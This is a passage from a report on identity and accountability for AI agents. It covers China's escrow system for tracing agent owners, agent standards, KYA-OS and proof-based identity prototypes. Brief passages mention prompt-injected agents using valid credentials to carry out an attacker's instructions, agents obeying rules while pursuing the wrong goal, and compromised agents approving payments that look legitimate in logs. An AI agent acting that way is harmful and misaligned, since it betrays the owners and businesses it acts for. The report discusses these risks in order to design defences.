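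Supporters can reply that Web Bot Auth itself is open to everyone. Meunier and Major's method requires no prior relationship between agent and website, and they say it should help small developers as well as large ones. A shop can recognise the student's agent from one week to the next without asking Visa. This improves on sharing a secret key with every shop, which only a large company could arrange. But the shop can still turn her agent away, and since the Amazon ruling did not decide whether agents must identify themselves, the agent might have a better chance if it pretended to be a person.

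Another reply is that shops need somebody to check developers, because otherwise a banned fraudster could return under a new name, as on Moltbook. A small shop can't investigate thousands of developers, and Visa has experience checking businesses. This justifies a list, but not leaving one company in charge of it.

Several lists would reduce that company's power. Eco says Visa's specification allows for other organisations to run lists in the future, and Mastercard already has its own. Shikiar argues in the World Economic Forum article that no single company should try to vouch for every agent transaction, and calls for open standards instead. FIDO's standards could make it easier for a new list to compete, although people from Visa and Mastercard, which run the existing lists, chair its payments group.

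SpruceID would rely less on lists of agents. An agent could carry credentials from several issuers, such as a government, a bank and an employer, and show a shop only the ones the shop needed. The student might prove that she is a real person with a bank account, even if Visa had no record of her agent. SpruceID estimates that more than 840 million people are now eligible for digital credentials of this general kind, up from about 65 million in 2021. But a shop would still have to choose which issuers to trust, and it might choose only the largest.

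The objection is strongest against a setting that admits every listed agent and blocks all others. A shop could instead let the student's signed agent browse at a modest rate and ask her neighbour to approve each order in person. Visa and Mastercard could help by publishing their criteria, setting a deadline for decisions and giving rejected developers a way to appeal.

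## China's national system: a verified owner whom platforms cannot see

SpruceID suggested that a bank or another regulated organisation could keep a private record of who owns an agent. China has designed a national system on a similar principle, but government agencies keep the record. An agent can prove to a shop that it has a verified owner without revealing who the owner is. A court or police force can identify the owner by making separate legal demands to two agencies, which each hold half of the information.

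The system's designers described it publicly in July 2026. Their lead author runs Red Date Technology, a Hong Kong company that helped build the system and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The others work for government bodies involved in the project. The designers are unusually frank about the system's weaknesses, but outsiders cannot inspect the software to confirm how it works. The designers planned to open the system to the public between July and September 2026, but it does not appear to have opened by early December.

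### The case for hiding the owner

Suppose Wen, a photographer in Chengdu, uses one agent to sell his old cameras, book hospital appointments and look for work. If the agent gave his name to every service, a recruitment company that obtained the other services' records could learn that he had visited a cancer clinic. An agent can leave many more of these records than a person would, because it can contact hundreds of services in an afternoon.

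*Who is the 'I' in AI?* defines an agent's total identity as the union of its partial identities in all the domains where it operates. A stranger could easily assemble that union using the owner's name. The paper favours letting an agent reveal only what each check requires, because the rest may be unnecessary or even dangerous to share.

By contrast, commercial identity products for agents usually link every action to a named person and let the operator monitor it, according to the Chinese designers. This suits an employer, which already knows its staff. Giving a public marketplace every owner's name is riskier, because the marketplace has commercial reasons to collect information about its customers.

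Chinese platforms can already verify people without learning their names, through a national identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security (公安部), China's police ministry. The ministry's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025) allows a person to apply for a "network number", a string of letters and digits that corresponds to them but contains no readable personal details. A platform may not also ask someone who uses the number for their identity details unless that person agrees or the law requires it, according to a newspaper guide, 羊城晚报's *什么是网号、网证？* (2026). A platform that has to verify users but doesn't have to keep their identity documents receives only the result of the check.

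The service is free and voluntary. According to the ministry's first-year figures, reported in *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 筑牢数字屏障守护公民个人身份信息安全* (管, 2026), 40 million people had enrolled and more than 530 apps and websites were connected. Those enrolled make up about 3 per cent of China's population, so most people would presumably have to enrol before they could link an agent.

### How Wen links his agent

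The State Information Center (SIC) keeps the records of agents. It belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Wen would link his agent like this:

1. *Identity check.* Wen opens the SIC's application, which sends him to the police ministry's service. The service verifies who he is, using a facial check and a test that he is a live person.
2. *Reference number.* The service tells the SIC that Wen is a real person and gives it a reference number for him, but not his name. It would give any other organisation a different number, so two organisations cannot match their records by comparing numbers.
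3. *Personal identifier.* The SIC issues Wen an identifier that he can use for all his agents.
4. *Agent's key.* Wen installs a connector from the SIC on his own computer, phone or cloud account. The agent has a private key, which never leaves it, and the SIC records the matching public key.
5. *Credential.* The SIC signs a verifiable credential that links Wen's identifier to the agent's public key. It contains neither his name nor the reference number. When the agent uses it, a shop learns only that a verified owner exists.
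6. *Address.* The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which administers web addresses ending in .cn, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address. Other software can use it to find the agent and its public key.

Afterwards, the information is divided up as the designers intended:

| Body | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Police ministry's identity service | Wen's name and reference number | Any record of his agents |
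| SIC | The reference number, Wen's personal identifier, and his agents' public keys and addresses | His name |
| CNNIC | Each agent's address, location online and public key | Any link between an agent and Wen |
| A shop the agent uses | The agent's address and the proofs it has presented | Wen's name, reference number and personal identifier |

Wen goes through the identity check only once. He has to link each additional agent himself, and the designers treat linking an agent as accepting responsibility for it. They also say that a person who never links an agent is not responsible for it, but this can only be true within their system, because a court could still hold Wen liable for an unlinked agent if other evidence connected him to it.

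For a company, the SIC uses the market regulator's register of organisations instead of the police ministry's service. The designers focus on individuals because company registration is mostly public.

### Proofs, revocation and shared keys

When Wen's agent lists a camera on a marketplace that requires a verified owner, the connector creates a new proof from the credential. The marketplace checks the proof, sees only the details the proof discloses, and keeps a record in case of a dispute. The agent repeats this for every call that needs a proof. Services that don't need to hold anyone responsible can accept the agent without a proof.

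These records show which agent made a call, but not necessarily what it wrote during the session. The agent can also sign individual messages, such as an offer to sell a camera for 6,000 yuan, which would give the buyer better evidence of what it wrote. Neither method covers harm that an agent causes outside the system, for example by sending an ordinary email.

As with other signed requests, a copied proof should be of little use if the marketplace accepts each proof only once. The design includes some protection against hijacking while Wen is linking the agent, but otherwise does not cover compromised devices.

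Revocation takes effect the next time a service checks a proof. If the SIC cancels the credential at 14:00 and the agent contacts the marketplace at 14:03, the marketplace refuses the agent. This is quicker than waiting for one of AIP's tokens to expire. But the cancellation does not undo a sale from 13:59, and it has no effect on a service that never checks proofs.

The SIC can also revoke by reference number, which stops all of Wen's agents without revealing his name. *VERA* (2026) recommends cancelling a single delegation instead. Revoking everything makes sense against a fraudster with fifty agents, but if only Wen's camera-selling agent had malfunctioned, revoking everything could also stop the agent booking his hospital appointments.

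The rules allow the SIC to do this only after a formal request from an authorised government agency, although it is technically able to act alone. The designers have not decided which agencies can make requests or how Wen could appeal.

When agents share a connector, their signatures don't show which of them acted. Suppose Wen's agent starts one helper to set prices and another to answer buyers. If both use its connector, they also sign with its private key and don't need credentials of their own. An investigator can then trace a false description to the group but not to the helper that wrote it. A court may not need to know which helper it was to hold Wen responsible, but whoever repairs the software will. Wen can avoid the problem by giving each helper its own connector and linking each connector separately.

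### One fraudulent sale, traced to its owner

Fang pays 6,000 yuan for one of Wen's cameras. It never arrives, and the agent stops replying. Fang goes to the police, who trace the sale as follows:

1. *Marketplace record.* The police obtain the proof that the marketplace kept, which gives them the agent's address.
2. *Demand to the SIC.* They present a legal order naming the agent, and the SIC hands over the reference number.
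3. *Demand to the identity service.* They present a second legal order, and the police ministry's service tells them that the number belongs to Wen.

The SIC still doesn't know Wen's name, and the identity service doesn't know which agent the case concerns. Only the investigators know both. An employee who leaked either agency's records would not expose any agent's owner, whereas a leak from a single database of names and agents would expose every owner.

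The trace doesn't show that Wen committed fraud. He may have sent the camera and the courier lost it, or the agent may have advertised a camera he had never owned. The police know whom to question, and a court can decide whether he is guilty.

Dividing the records also makes tracing harder to supervise. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to reconstruct a complete trace. An inspector might see that the SIC had released 500 reference numbers in a month, but not whose names the police obtained. Letting one body match the logs would solve this, but that body could then identify owners too. The system does not notify Wen of the trace, so he would learn about it only if the investigators told him.

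### Why a remedy needs a person

The designers argue that when an agent's action has legal consequences, accountability has legal force only if the action can be traced to a legal person. Fang needs a person or company to claim against. They consider three other approaches useful but insufficient. Transparency can show her what the agent did, a reputation system can warn the next buyer, and preventive limits might have stopped the sale, but none of these gives her someone to sue once the money is gone.

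This is a strong argument about lawsuits, but Fang may not need to sue. The marketplace could hold her payment until the camera arrived, or her bank could reverse the charge. If the marketplace required a deposit from every seller, it could also compensate her without knowing who Wen was. These arrangements work best for small losses of predictable size. If an agent ruined a business or published private medical records, a deposit probably wouldn't cover the damage, and a court might need to order somebody to stop.

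Even where an agent must be traceable to a person, a bank could provide the link instead of the state, as SpruceID proposes. The national system's designers reply that government verification is a firmer basis than a company's word, and that countries already require banks to identify their customers. Both points support keeping some record of the owner, but neither shows that the government must keep it.

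### Escrow, wallets and shared control

In China's design, the state holds an owner's identity in escrow, as a third party that releases it only under agreed conditions. The designers compare this with two alternatives.

With a wallet, such as the European Union's digital identity wallet, Wen keeps signed credentials on his own device and chooses what to disclose. The Chinese system's designers object that he could disclose nothing, and that asking him about each transaction would be impractical when an agent makes thousands of decisions. If he disappeared after taking Fang's money, the wallet would provide no other way to reach him. These objections are weaker before a sale, when a marketplace could refuse to let Wen's agent sell anything until he gave his name, and he could set a general rule for the agent to follow. But the marketplace would then know his name, which the Chinese system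 is meant to avoid.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* identifies two problems with credentials that work without a central authority. No issuer of agent credentials is as widely trusted as Let's Encrypt is for website certificates. There is also no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but that doesn't suit an agent that runs for months. China's system largely avoids both problems because it has a national issuer and checks proofs at each call.

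A wallet also doesn't guarantee privacy from the state. EU law forbids issuers of wallet credentials from tracking how holders use them without the holders' permission. But the designers note that under the current technical framework, a credential carries the same issuer signature every time its holder presents it. An issuer that obtained a shop's records could recognise that signature and find out that the holder had used the credential there.

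The other alternative is a threshold scheme, which uses encryption to require several parties to agree before anyone can identify an owner. For example, five organisations could each hold one share of a key, and any three shares would be enough to decrypt Wen's name. Two organisations could not decrypt it, even under police pressure.

| | State escrow | Wallet | Threshold scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
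| Who can reveal the owner? | Two agencies together, on legal demand | The owner | A set number of keyholders, such as three of five |
| Can a court identify an unwilling owner? | Yes | Not from the wallet alone | Yes, if enough keyholders take part |
| What prevents an improper trace? | Law and procedure | The owner's refusal | Encryption, as long as enough keyholders refuse |
| Main weakness | The state can compel both agencies | The owner may disclose nothing | Lost keys or absent keyholders can block a proper trace |

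The designers concede that a threshold scheme resists abuse better than theirs. It would also protect better against theft. With their design, an attacker who copied the databases of both the SIC and the identity service could match the records by reference number, whereas a stolen encrypted name would be unreadable without three shares of the key.

They chose escrow mainly because the police ministry's service already returned a reference number instead of a name, and a threshold scheme would have meant rebuilding that service. They also point out that the Chinese state would probably appoint the keyholders. Those keyholders might not feel free to refuse a trace, even if encryption ensured that three of them had to take part.

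The designers favour escrow if companies that misuse personal data pose the greater danger to owners. They favour a wallet if the state does, because escrow gives the state the power that owners fear. They advise against using escrow at all where courts don't effectively restrain the authority that traces owners.

### One state, two agencies

The designers take no position on whether China meets this condition, saying that the question needs a legal analysis beyond their expertise. This is understandable, given whom they work for, but it leaves the most important question about the system unanswered. Published figures on traces, or a case in which a court had refused one, would give outsiders some evidence.

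They concede that the Chinese state can lawfully compel both agencies. The agencies belong to different parts of the government, so the division protects Wen from a curious employee or an improper demand to only one of them. It gives him no technical protection if the government compels both.

The division may be even weaker in police investigations. China's police answer to the ministry that runs the identity service, so they may need to approach only one agency outside their own ministry.

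Policy and law restrict who can make a demand, but no technical control rejects an improper demand from an authorised body or prevents the authorities from tracing every agent at once if the law permits it. The designers warn that a power meant for serious crime could spread to minor offences, civil disputes and routine surveillance. They recommend three safeguards that the system does not have: an independent oversight body, tracing powers that expire unless renewed at regular reviews, and public statistics.

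The SIC can also build a single profile of Wen's agents without knowing his name, because every agent he links has the same reference number. It could then get his name with one demand to the identity service. Giving each agent a separate number would prevent this, but would make it harder to stop all of a fraudster's agents at once.

The designers anticipate the harshest criticism of their system, which is that it lets the state watch people's agents and offers privacy only from businesses. They answer that linking is voluntary, that no business can see an owner's identity, and that neither agency can identify an owner alone. But linking may become less voluntary over time, because Wen will have little choice if banks, marketplaces and delivery companies all require proofs. Anyone the facial check wrongly rejects could also lose access to these services, and facial recognition makes more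 mistakes with some groups than with others.

### Straw owners, victims and bans

A straw owner is a real person who lends their name to someone else's agents. Suppose a fraudster pays a student 500 yuan to complete the identity check, then links 200 agents in the student's name. Every credential is genuine, and tracing any of the agents leads to the student. The police can ask the student who paid, but from there they have to rely on ordinary investigation. The fraudster could also have threatened the student or used a stolen identity instead of paying.

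The designers expect fraudsters to buy verified identities, because real-name registration has repeatedly created a black market in verified accounts. Checking identity only once makes this fraud cheaper, since a fraudster who pays for one facial check can link any number of agents. A new check for each agent would raise the price, but honest owners would have to go through it too. The SIC could also look for people with suspiciously many agents, since it can see which agents share a reference number.

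Fang can't discover who owns the agent that took her money, and neither can the marketplace. She can send a message to the agent's address, which might settle an honest mistake, but a fraudster will ignore it. Otherwise she depends on the authorities to start a trace, and they may have little interest in a missing camera. The designers accept this drawback because any method that let victims identify owners themselves would also help businesses learn owners' names, which the system is meant to prevent.

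If Fang lived in Germany, she would have even less chance. No agreement requires countries to recognise each other's agent identities or carry out each other's traces. The designers predict that countries whose courts restrain the state will refuse tracing requests from those whose courts do not, and that it will be hard for agents to do business between the two groups.

Hiding owners also makes it harder for platforms to enforce their rules. If the marketplace blocks Wen's agent, he can link another and return the same day, and the marketplace cannot tell that both agents are his. Only the SIC can see the connection, and it may act only after a formal government request.

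The answers to the five questions are therefore unusual here. A service that requires proofs can tell the agent from Wen. The identifier leads to an owner whom the government has verified, although that person may be a straw owner. Only an authority that can compel both agencies can see the name. A copied credential is of little use without the private key. A marketplace can cut off one agent and still let Wen log in, but it cannot keep him from sending a replacement. On Moltbook, an owner could return with a new X account because the site knew too little about its owners. The marketplace here does not know who the owner is either, although the government does.

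The system doesn't fully protect an owner's privacy, even from businesses. An agent has the same public address everywhere, so services that share their records can follow it from one to another. They won't find Wen's name in the credentials, but they may guess it if the agent sells from his photography studio and books appointments for his children.

### Seven standards on connecting agents

China also published seven national standards in June 2026 under the number GB/Z 185-2026. They are easy to confuse with the SIC's system because news reports described them as identity cards for agents. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the market regulator wanted a unified way to manage agents' identities so that agents from different companies could work together securely.

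The seven national standards cover more than identity. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (卢, 2026) lists their subjects as overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use. The standards are guidance, so companies don't have to follow them. By late July, agents in major industries had received a first batch of more than 2,000 identity codes, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (蔡, 2026).

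An identity code gives an agent a unique, traceable label. The SIC's system adds a way to hide the owner and a legal procedure for revealing them. A company could presumably use both, but the 2,000 codes don't show that anyone has linked an agent through the SIC. The market regulator has a role in both projects, since it published the standards and keeps the register the SIC uses to verify companies.

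### Whether the system opened on time

The SIC does not appear to have announced a public launch by early December 2026, more than two months after the planned period ended. It may have postponed the launch or admitted a small group of users without publicity. Two related projects made progress in the autumn, and either could easily be mistaken for the launch.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute, is building its own identity network for agents. It started a trial in Xiamen on 18 September, after one in Beijing. According to 新华网's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), the Xiamen centre registers agents, checks their identities and helps them find one another. Its first commercial use is an agent that traces the origin of goods from the BRICS countries. 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports that CAICT has opened the network to outside users.

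The other project is more confusing because CNNIC is also involved. In October, CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud introduced the AI Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI). According to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026), ATI relies on web domain names, certificates from two authorities and a tamper-proof log of registrations. Two agents check each other's identity before they open an encrypted connection. IT168 does not list the SIC or the police ministry among the participants, or describe anything like a trace through two agencies.

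| Project | Main organisations | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIC system | SIC, CNNIC and the police ministry's identity service | Prove that an agent has a verified owner without naming them | No sign of a public launch |
| GB/Z 185-2026 | Market regulator | Common guidance for connecting agents | In print, with a first batch of over 2,000 identity codes |
| CAICT network | CAICT | Register agents and help them find one another | Trials in Beijing and Xiamen |
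| ATI | CNNIC, Alibaba Cloud and others | Verify agents through domain names and certificates | Live on Alibaba Cloud's website |

IT168 calls ATI the country's first platform of its kind. CNNIC would have had reason to avoid that description if another agent identity system it takes part in had already opened. But this is weak evidence of a delay, because companies often use "first" loosely and CAICT's trials had already begun.

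The designers have promised to publish results after the launch, including the numbers of linked agents and traces and at least one account of something that went wrong. Government rules on data may limit them to ranges or trends, or stop them from publishing some figures. They have said they will not treat a low number of traces as proof of success. If the authorities traced nobody in the first year, the system might have deterred fraud, or it might have had too few users to attract any.

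## What has been built and what is missing

China's design combines owner checks, identifiers, revocation and tracing in one national system. Elsewhere, separate organisations provide these functions, and few of their systems work together. By December 2026 a company could issue an agent an identity on its own network and cancel that identity there, but an outside platform often could not check the identity, find the agent's owner or learn of the cancellation.

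### Seven functions

The table starts from what Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 and adds later developments. One entry, KYA-OS, is an open framework for identifying agents across organisations. Companies and governments may have systems they haven't described publicly, so the fourth column lists only what the projects in the table lack.

| Function | In live use | Draft or pilot | What these projects lack | Latest step |
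|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying owners | Visa's checks on developers, Entra's sponsors inside companies | vLEI credentials for agents, FIDO's work on linking agents to users | A check that any platform can use, for people as well as companies | GLEIF's vLEI paper, September 2026 |
| Issuing identifiers | SPIFFE, Entra Agent ID, China's identity codes | AIMS, KYA-OS | An identifier that most platforms accept | ATI in China, October 2026 |
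| Discovering agents and owners | Agent2Agent's cards, ATI | Web Bot Auth's cards | A directory that leads from any agent to a verified owner | ATI, October 2026 |
| Recognising credentials across organisations | Web Bot Auth, Visa's protocol | AIMS, KYA-OS | Shared meanings for permissions | Card networks' work on accepting each other's agents, September 2026 |
| Revoking everywhere | Cancellation by the issuer | AIMS, KYA-OS | A cancellation that reaches every service and every helper agent | An IETF group's adoption of AIMS, by September 2026 |
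| Keeping evidence | Each company's own logs | AP2's mandates and receipts, EMVCo's framework | A common record across companies | Nvidia's agent safety platform, September 2026 |
| Assigning liability | Contracts and general law | None | Rules for an agent that exceeds its authority | Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity, September 2026 |

#### Owners and identifiers

An agent's owner is easiest to verify when someone has already checked their identity for another reason, as employers do with their staff. Owners of consumer agents are harder to verify. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, points out that businesses have little or no control over how these agents identify themselves. It describes FIDO's work on tying an agent's credential to its user as still in its early phases.

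Identifiers for agents inside companies are more developed. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. But many employees install agents on their own computers and let them use the employee's account, which NIST warns makes it hard to maintain a central register of agents. Credentials from one supplier's identity software also may not work with another's, because the products use different formats and trust different issuers.

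#### Finding an agent and recognising its credentials

Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which the Linux Foundation now maintains, lets an agent publish a card at a standard web address. The card gives the agent's name, its skills and the kind of login it requires. Its publisher can sign it, so other agents can detect later changes. But the publisher also writes the card, as with Web Bot Auth, so a fraudster could sign one that names the design firm as the agent's operator.

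Cards help an agent find a supplier, but a marketplace investigating a missing payment has already dealt with the agent and needs to find its owner. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews proposals for agent directories, including one modelled on the system that turns web addresses into server locations. It concludes that these proposals can show an agent is valid and easy to locate, but mostly don't connect its actions to a legally responsible person.

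When an agent presents a credential from another organisation, the receiving service is unfamiliar with the issuer and unsure what the permissions mean, as the outside companies were in Dana's case. Web signatures only help the service recognise the provider.

#### Revocation, evidence and liability

The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP) is a standard for the kind of security notices that services are expected to act on under AIMS. Only subscribers receive the notices, so CAEP speeds up revocation mainly among organisations that already cooperate.

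The evidence of what an agent did is also split between companies. Dana's insurer might record that a translation agent read five letters, while the translation company records only a job number. To connect the two entries, an investigator needs both companies' logs and a reference that appears in both. Otsuka and colleagues found work on common formats for such logs, but none in wide use.

Even complete logs can mislead. Enterprise Security Tech describes security guidance warning that compromised agents could approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in the records. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions therefore want records that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. AP2's mandates record this difference for purchases, as long as the mandate matches the user's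 instructions.

More detailed records also worsen the conflict between tracing agents and protecting their owners' privacy. Otsuka and colleagues found no system that fully achieves both.

They also concluded in April that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. Existing law still applies to agents. Lin and colleagues note that an AI has no legal personality and that agency law attributes an agent's actions to the person it acts for. But a court would have to decide how that principle applies when a user, an owner and a provider each blame the other two.

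### What governments have started

According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST's February 2026 concept paper proposed a demonstration using commercial products at the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The demonstration would produce a practical guide to managing agents in enterprises. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, says NIST received more than 600 formal responses.

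The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. But the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments on whether a demonstration would be the best approach. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "artificial intelligence".) NIST's most recent post on the subject, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October. The work has moved from questions to principles, and a practical guide would come later.

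NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a separate AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February to develop standards that let different organisations' systems work together. The NCCoE would show companies how to use those standards. Neither programme requires a private platform to verify an agent's owner. Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity.

Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, said in August that its agencies also had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that he wanted one as the basis for deciding what each agent may do. His office planned to start testing tools in the autumn. Unrelated shops and banks will probably find it harder to agree on a common system than these agencies, which belong to one government.

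Singapore's guidance is more specific. An October 2025 document from its Cyber Security Agency tells organisations to:

- keep a register of trusted agents
- authenticate agents with verifiable credentials and short-lived tokens
- stop agents from passing privileges to one another without explicit authorisation.

Otsuka and colleagues call these requirements, but the document they cite is a draft for public consultation. Singapore followed the draft in January 2026 with a broader governance framework covering accountability, transparency, human oversight and data. A discussion paper published with the October draft describes agent identity and delegation as an unresolved problem and calls for standard protocols.

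The EU's digital identity wallet could be a different starting point. The regulation behind it took effect on 20 May 2024 and requires wallets for people, not agents. Otsuka and colleagues suggest that the same cryptography could help authorise an agent. For example, Leila could use her wallet to sign the mandate that lets Errand buy a tent. The shop would have good evidence that a real person had approved the mandate's limits, but it would still need a separate way to recognise the agent that arrived while she was asleep.

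### KYA-OS

The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group that develops open identity standards, wants organisations to recognise one another's agents without signing an agreement first. In March 2026 it received a draft specification called MCP-I from Vouched, a company that sells identity checks. On 22 April, DIF renamed the specification KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, because it now covers more than the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

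An agent using KYA-OS has a decentralised identifier (DID), which other parties can look up to find its public key. DIDs don't all depend on one central register. The agent's user gives it permission through a verifiable credential that states what it may do. In the tent example, a shop could check the agent's key, confirm that Leila was the buyer and read the limits she had set.

Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of support:

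| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Existing login identifiers and signed tokens |
| 2 | Full checks of DIDs, credentials for delegation, and support for revocation |
| 3 | Management of an agent from creation to retirement, permanent audit records, and full support for KYA-OS on both sides |

KYA-OS's levels let companies start with systems they already have, but "KYA-OS compatible" could mean very different things depending on the level. A bank that needs to cancel an agent's authority would have to ask for Level 2, because Level 1 doesn't guarantee revocation.

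DIF argues that central identity systems break down when agents work across organisations. Otsuka and colleagues reply that decentralised systems still need somebody to maintain registers, lists of cancelled credentials and rules about whom to trust.

By April several organisations had formed a task force to refine the KYA-OS specification and build prototypes. Early demonstrations included purchases by verified agents. The Decentralized Identity Foundation gives no figures for regular use, so KYA-OS belongs with the drafts and pilots.

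### The April survey and its verdicts

Otsuka and colleagues examined whether existing documents and technologies could support an agent's identity from enrolment to retirement. They reviewed about 80 research papers, standards, regulations and company reports, mostly from 2024 to 2026. They then assessed ten standards and other documents on four functions: authentication, authorisation and delegation, credential issuance and portability, and governance.

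| Document or standard | Verdict in April 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Available | Identify programs but don't authorise them |
| OAuth 2.0 | Partial | Handles one delegation well, but not long chains |
| SAML, a standard for company logins | Fails | Assumes a person using a browser |
| Model Context Protocol | Partial | Leaves identity to other systems |
| Agent2Agent | Partial | Protects cards from alteration but has gaps in consent and permissions |
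| OpenID Foundation's paper on agents | Partial | Relies on approval requests that agents could produce too quickly for people |
| AIMS | Partial | Unfinished draft with empty security sections |
| EU wallet regulation | Infrastructure for humans | Serves citizens instead of agents |
| NIST's concept paper | Directional | Offers no instructions for building a system |
| OWASP's list of ten agent risks | Directional | Recommends protections but defines no identity protocol |

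"Available" means ready for production, and "directional" means sound in principle but without implementation instructions. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not laboratory test results. They are useful for finding gaps, but a company can't use them to predict how often a system will fail.

Several entries need updating or qualification. The security sections of AIMS are no longer empty, but AIMS is still a draft, so "partial" still fits. NIST has published principles since April but no demonstration, so "directional" also fits.

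Calling both SPIFFE and WIMSE "available" overstates how ready WIMSE is. NIST still called WIMSE an emerging standard in August. Block's experience shows that a capable company can use it, but "available" describes the older SPIFFE better.

The verdict on OAuth does not account for some OAuth extensions, such as Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program ask for a precise permission. For example, an agent could request permission to pay $229 to one shop instead of general access to payments. This reduces the problem of broad permissions, although two companies could still interpret the same request differently.

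The table also leaves out Web Bot Auth and the payment protocols, which matter most to a shop that receives unfamiliar agents. The survey describes Chinese rules for labelling AI content and registering AI services. China's seven standards for connecting agents and the public description of its system for hiding owners came later.

#### Five gaps

Otsuka and colleagues name five gaps that they believe current technology doesn't close.

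Valid credentials don't show why an agent opened a database. After a prompt injection, for example, an agent can use its own valid credentials to carry out an attacker's instructions. Software can enforce rules about observable behaviour, but an agent might follow every rule while working towards the wrong goal.

No deployed standard exists for checking long chains of delegation. WorkOS, which sells login software, tells developers whose systems depend on such chains to "expect to pioneer". The prototype in Prakash's AIP shows that software can carry proof of delegation along a chain, but it doesn't ensure that other companies will accept that proof.

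*Identity integrity.* An owner can run hundreds of copies under one identity, or an attacker can take control of an agent without stealing or altering its credential. Copies matter when a platform counts votes or reviews, because one owner could use them to pose as many users.

Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey by the software company Gravitee in which organisations reported 82 per cent confidence that they could govern their agents, but monitored or secured an average of 47.1 per cent of them. Blocking every unregistered agent may lower the monitored share, since employees can move their agents to services the company doesn't monitor. Strict rules also favour large companies over small developers who can't afford an identity team.

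*Cost.* If every agent checked every other agent, the number of pairs would be:

n(n − 1) / 2

A hundred agents would make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand would make 499,500. These counts are upper limits, because most agents will deal with only a few others. The total checking time also depends on the kind of check. At the speed Prakash measured for AIP, one processor could check a million tokens with a single grant in about 49 seconds. Proving which program an agent is running can take far longer.

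### Which key, and which code?

Suppose a thief copies the private key of the design firm's purchasing agent and uses it with a different program. A marketplace will accept the program's signatures because they show which key made them, not which code was running. The firm could also get one version of the agent approved and then run another, with the same result.

Booth and colleagues asked in their February paper whether an agent's identity should depend on particular hardware or software, and how anyone would enforce that. One answer is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The processor can sign a statement about the code it has loaded there, which a marketplace can check. But the marketplace has to trust the processor's maker, and the firm running the agent can still run the same code on many processors.

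Companies are starting to combine hardware checks with limits on agents. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that controls agents while they run and can add hardware monitoring of their identity and access.

Lin and colleagues built a prototype called Binding Agent ID (BAID) that replaces the chip's statement with a mathematical proof. It uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and proves that this exact program produced the result. The proof can keep the program's inputs private. BAID works as follows:

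1. *Registration.* The owner passes an identity check that doesn't publish their name, then records the agent on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. The agent's identifier includes digital fingerprints of its program and settings and a reference to its owner.
2. *Owner check.* A camera scans the person operating the agent. The software turns the face into a list of 128 numbers and compares it with the owner's stored list.
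3. *Settings check.* The agent proves that its current settings match the fingerprint on the blockchain.
4. *Conversation.* Each time the agent completes a turn, it generates a proof that also covers the previous one. Nobody can remove or reorder a turn without breaking the chain.
5. *Verification.* The other party checks the final proof and a credential in which the owner states what the agent may do.

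The face check accepts the person if:

(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) ≥ τ

Here *a* is the new scan, *b* is the stored one and *τ* is the chosen threshold. The score is 1 when *a* and *b* point in exactly the same direction. Without revealing either scan, the proof shows that the score reached the threshold.

#### What the proofs cost

Lin and colleagues tested BAID on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 gigabytes of memory:

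| Stage | Running the program | Generating the proof | Checking the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 9 ms | 15.00 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Agent's settings | 13 ms | 31.35 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn | 17 ms | 40.14 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.68 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.29 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

A shop could check these proofs easily, but the agent's side would need about 2 minutes 43 seconds to generate them for a three-turn conversation. That delay might be acceptable when buying a house. An agent comparing tents at 50 shops, with one 38-second proof for each, would need about 32 minutes for the proofs alone. A million such proofs would take this computer about 440 days, although specialised hardware could be much faster.

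Registration has a separate cost because Ethereum, the blockchain design that BAID uses, charges for computation in units called gas. Registering a user took 390,325 units, registering an agent took 507,763, and an update took 128,837. A simple transfer of Ethereum's currency takes 21,000. The owner would need to record a new fingerprint whenever the program changed, so the cost of frequent updates would add up.

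#### What the proofs leave out

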